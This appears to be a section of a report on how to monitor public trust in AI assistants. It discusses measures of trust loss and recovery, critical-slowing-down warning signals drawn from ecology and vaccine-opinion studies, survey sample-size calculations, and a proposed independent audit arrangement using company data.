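Suppose trust in an assistant averages 60 on a 100-point scale, falls to 45 after an error and has recovered to 52.5 three weeks later. The depth is 15 points and the half-recovery time is three weeks. If trust in a rival assistant falls from 58 to 52 over the same period, the spread is 6 ÷ 15, or 0.4.

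The warning sign would be a series of similar errors, each causing a deeper, longer or wider loss of trust than the last. But a later error may cause a greater loss simply because it was more serious or had more news coverage. It would help if surveys also asked about trust in an unrelated source, such as the weather service. If that falls just as much, people have probably become more distrustful in general.

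Some spread of distrust is reasonable when sources are alike. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the same AI answered questions in two subjects, and its confident errors in one lowered bets on the other by 0.56 times as much as bets on the first. A spread of 0.5 might be justified between two chatbots trained in much the same way, but it would be alarming between a chatbot and a hospital.

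Recovery is harder to measure than how far trust falls. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* that measuring recovery requires a clearly defined disturbance and knowledge of when things have returned to normal. A quarterly survey would miss a three-week recovery, and a second scandal in the second week would make the result impossible to interpret. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* proposes measuring recovery after each identified shock in social and technical systems, and monitoring trust would involve something similar.

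The share of people who suspect dishonesty may be the best indicator of whether a loss of trust will last, because trust recovers more slowly after deceit than after other bad conduct. Nobody seems to have tracked this share over time. When Jones and colleagues asked students a similar question after an experiment, the students found error and deliberate misdirection almost equally plausible. A survey should let people answer "don't know". A rising share might warn of collapse, or it might mean that the company really had misled people.

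### Divided opinion and rejected advice

*Polarisation* is the gap in trust between groups, such as supporters of rival parties. Americans' overall confidence in scientists fell by 14 points between 2020 and 2023, while the gap between the parties grew by almost 20. A widening gap suggests that people have begun to judge sources by whose side they seem to be on, and if so, better accuracy will win back few of them. But politics alone can widen the gap, and in this case the widening and the overall fall appeared in the same surveys, so polarisation gave no obvious advance warning.

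The *rejection rate* for accurate advice is the share of correct recommendations that people don't follow. It measures the harm a collapse of trust causes, so it rises too late to prevent the first damage. It can also rise for reasons other than distrust, such as when people can't afford to follow the advice or can't get to a clinic. Measles vaccination in the Philippines, for example, was already falling before the dengue vaccine scare.

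### Slower recovery as a sign of a tipping point

Recovery time has attracted interest because it may give a general warning of sudden change. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, review evidence from lakes, the climate, financial markets and the brain. Some systems have a *tipping point*, beyond which they shift abruptly to a different state. Such a system may look almost unchanged as it approaches that point, but it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called *critical slowing down*.

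A ball resting in a bowl works the same way. In a steep bowl, it rolls quickly back to the bottom after a push. As the bowl becomes shallower, the ball rests in the same place but takes longer to return, until eventually a small push sends it over the edge.

Slower recovery also changes ordinary ups and downs, so researchers can look for it without waiting for a large shock. Suppose that each week

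next week's deviation from normal trust = *a* × this week's deviation + a random shock

The *autocorrelation*, *a*, is the fraction of one week's deviation that carries over to the next. A disturbance shrinks by half in ln 0.5 ÷ ln *a* weeks, and the standard deviation of trust is that of the shocks divided by √(1 − *a*²).

| Carry-over (*a*) | Weeks to lose half of a disturbance | Size of fluctuations compared with shocks |
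|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 times |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.7 times |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.3 times |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 3.2 times |

As *a* approaches 1, trust takes longer to recover and fluctuates more, even if average trust and the size of the shocks stay the same. In Lee and Moray's equation for trust in a pasteurisation plant, the carry-over is 0.57 per trial, but they did not examine whether it rises before operators give up on a machine.

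### The nearest test, on vaccines

No one seems to have demonstrated critical slowing down for trust in AI or in experts. *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior* (Pananos, Bury and colleagues, 2017) comes closest. It studied opinions about the measles vaccine before and after an outbreak that began at Disneyland in California in late 2014.

In their model, people favour vaccination more when measles is common, when the vaccine seems less risky and when most others favour it. If *x* is the share who favour it, then

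rate of change of *x* = κ*x*(1 − *x*)(−ω + *I* + δ(2*x* − 1))

Here κ is how fast people copy one another, ω the perceived risk of the vaccine relative to the disease, *I* the share infected, and δ the strength of social norms. Suppose nobody is infected and almost everyone favours vaccination, apart from a small share *y* = 1 − *x*. Then *x* is close to 1, and the equation reduces to

rate of change of *y* ≈ −κ(δ − ω)*y*

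As long as norms (δ) are stronger than perceived risk (ω), opposition to vaccination (*y*) shrinks back towards zero at a rate proportional to δ − ω. If that difference falls to a tenth of its former size, opinion takes ten times as long to recover from a small scare. When ω exceeds δ, opposition grows and vaccination collapses.

The researchers looked for this pattern in tweets from 2011 to 2016 and in Google searches. Among favourable tweets from California, fluctuations and autocorrelation both rose for several years before the outbreak and fell afterwards. Results for the whole United States were less consistent, and autocorrelation rose in only one of the two sets of tweets. Among unfavourable tweets, autocorrelation rose before the outbreak in only one of three data sets.

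Vaccination did not collapse. Pananos and colleagues interpret the later fall in the signals as the population moving away from a tipping point because the outbreak had frightened people. That fits their model, but an outsider could equally call the earlier rise a false alarm. Even in their simulations, where the tipping point certainly existed, each signal rose and then fell in only 63% to 67% of runs. More encouragingly, the signals stayed flat in simulated outbreaks far from a tipping point.

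Trust may not have a tipping point, and could instead decline smoothly as errors come to light. A tipping point could arise because people who stop using a source no longer see the evidence that would bring them back (the hot stove effect), and because people copy their friends' opinions. Scheffer and colleagues note that the signals that precede a tipping point can also appear before gradual change, and that they can't warn of a sudden outside shock. The British government's announcement about BSE and the manufacturer's about the dengue vaccine were both such shocks.

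Results from ecology are mixed too. Dakos and colleagues reviewed about 20 years of real-world studies and found that most warning signals performed well in the majority of cases. However, researchers who study only past collapses can overrate a signal, because they don't see how often it appears without a collapse. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) says that proposed methods hardly ever include their expected error rates. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, add that abrupt shifts and slowing down can each occur without the other.

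More recent work still casts doubt on early warning signals. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, conclude that the signals don't show when a change will come or what kind it will be, and that some systems recover faster before they tip. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports a failure to predict the collapse of honey bee colonies, even though researchers can monitor colonies far more closely than public opinion.

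Surveys of trust are also too infrequent for this method. *No warning for slow transitions* (van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer) shows that records must be long enough to capture how fast the system responds. An annual survey produces only ten figures in a decade. When Pananos and colleagues grouped favourable tweets by week instead of by day, the expected rise in autocorrelation disappeared.

### What vaccine monitoring can and can't do

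Vaccines are the best precedent for monitoring trust, because health authorities record what people do as well as what they say. *Assessing Vaccination Sentiments with Online Social Media* (Salathé and Khandelwal, 2011) followed 101,853 social media users for almost six months after a new influenza vaccine appeared. Official estimates of vaccination were higher in regions where users wrote about the vaccine more favourably. Users mostly exchanged information with people who shared their view, and in most online communities one view dominated.

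Such clusters may themselves be a warning sign, since neighbours' opinions should become more alike near a tipping point. Phillips, Anand and Bauch tested this idea only in a simulated network (*Spatial early warning signals of social and epidemiological tipping points*, 2020).

Search data can give a short warning. *Social Data*, a study of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, found that daily vaccinations followed vaccine-related search interest in nearly every state, with lags of up to 14 days. That is enough time to move staff and doses, but not to rebuild confidence. The searches also reflected demand for appointments, which depends on more than trust.

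Opposition to vaccines can grow quickly. *Agent Based Model of Anti-Vaccination Movements* examined online activity in one American and one Polish case and found sharp bursts separated by quiet periods. Longer-term averages hide these bursts, which leave governments much less time to prepare than a slow change of opinion does.

Monitoring has therefore worked better for measuring and locating distrust than for predicting it. The two Philippine surveys were conducted in 2015 and 2018, before and after the 2017 scare, so they measured the loss of confidence only when it was too late to prevent it. More frequent surveys would have detected the loss sooner, but they probably would not have shown any sign of it before the manufacturer's announcement.

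### How many people a survey needs

A survey large enough to measure the level of trust may be too small to detect an early fall. Suppose 21% of people trust AI's information and the share drops to 18% by the next survey. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% *power*) and accept a 5% risk of reporting one that didn't happen. The number of people needed in each survey is approximately

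n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With these figures,

n = 7.84 × (0.1659 + 0.1476) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 2,730

Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll had 1,397 respondents. Two polls of that size would detect the fall in trust only about 52% of the time, even if both were simple random samples.

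The real chance of detecting the fall is probably lower. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* gives the poll's margin of error as 3.3 points, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.6. The margin is presumably wider because the answers were weighted to match the population. A margin of 3.3 makes the poll about as precise as a simple random sample of 880 people, which would cut the chance of detecting the fall to about 36%. Each poll would need around 4,300 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

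Detecting a fall from 21% to 11% would take only about 210 people in each simple random sample. Ordinary polls can therefore confirm a collapse, but they are likely to miss the first few percentage points of the decline.

Surveying the same people twice takes fewer people than surveying a new sample each time, because differences between individuals partly cancel out. If people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.6, about 1,100 people would be enough to detect the three-point fall. The sample would have to include people who had stopped using AI, and some participants would drop out between rounds.

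### Comparing the indicators

The table lists the indicators roughly in order of how early they might give warning. The lead times and risks are judgements, because nobody has recorded all of these indicators through a collapse of trust.

| Indicator | Likely lead time | Available now? | Risk of false alarm | How well tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence gap | Months or years | For test questions, rarely for real use | Medium | Good measure, untested as a warning |
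| Perception gap | Months or years | In a few experiments | Medium | Good measure, untested as a warning |
| Checking rate | Months | In experiments and some surveys | High | Measured, untested as a warning |
| Acceptance gap | Weeks or months | In experiments | Medium | Measured, untested as a warning |
| Half-recovery time | Weeks, if any | In laboratory studies | High | Mixed results in ecology, untested for trust |
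| Dishonesty share | Weeks | Hardly at all | Medium | Proposal |
| Spread to other sources | Days or weeks | In laboratory studies | Medium | Proposal outside the laboratory |
| Polarisation | Unclear | Yes, for scientists and AI | High | Good measure, doubtful as a warning |
| Depth of the fall | Little | In laboratory studies | High | Measured, untested as a warning |
| Average stated trust | Little or none | Yes | High for small falls, low for large ones | Good measure of a fall that has happened |
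| Rejection of accurate advice | None | For vaccines, rarely for AI | Medium | Good measure of harm |

No indicator in the table is early, reliable and widely available. The confidence and perception gaps come closest, because auditors could start measuring both now with known methods. These gaps would show that trust was vulnerable. If trust did fall, the dishonesty share and spread would help show whether the fall was becoming a collapse.

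Watching more indicators also makes false alarms more likely. If ten independent indicators each gave a false alarm in 5% of quarters, at least one would do so in about 40% of quarters. Acting only on at least two alarms in the same quarter would reduce this to about 9%. Real indicators often respond to the same cause, such as a week of bad headlines, so two alarms at once are weaker confirmation than this calculation suggests. Whoever runs the monitoring should choose the thresholds in advance and publish the false alarms.

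### Data that only AI companies hold

An outsider can test an assistant's accuracy, but only its developer has the full record of what people ask it. Without it, auditors can't know whether their test questions resemble real ones, and the confidence gap varies too much between tasks for them to guess. The developer can also see how often users open a source, ask for a second attempt or correct the assistant, and whether they return after a bad answer. It knows when it changed the model, whereas an outside researcher could mistake the effects for a change in users. It may also have the model's internal probabilities, which would show whether an answer sounded more certain than they implied.

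Companies lack some essential information too. Their records don't show whether a user believed an answer, checked it on another website or acted on it at a doctor's appointment, and often don't show whether the answer was right. A user who leaves may have lost trust, found a cheaper product or finished her degree. No company can see its competitors' records, so none can measure by itself how far a loss of trust has spread.

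A workable arrangement might be for each company to give an independent auditor a random sample of questions, with personal details removed, and monthly figures for each subject on how often users check answers and how often they leave. The auditor would check the answers, survey current and former users, and publish the gaps for every company in the same form. Companies have reason to resist this, since the first published figures could cause the loss of trust they were meant to predict. Researchers without access to company data could instead pay volunteers to share their conversations and answer a short survey each month. Volunteers may be more careful than other users, but researchers could keep following them after they switched assistants or stopped using AI.
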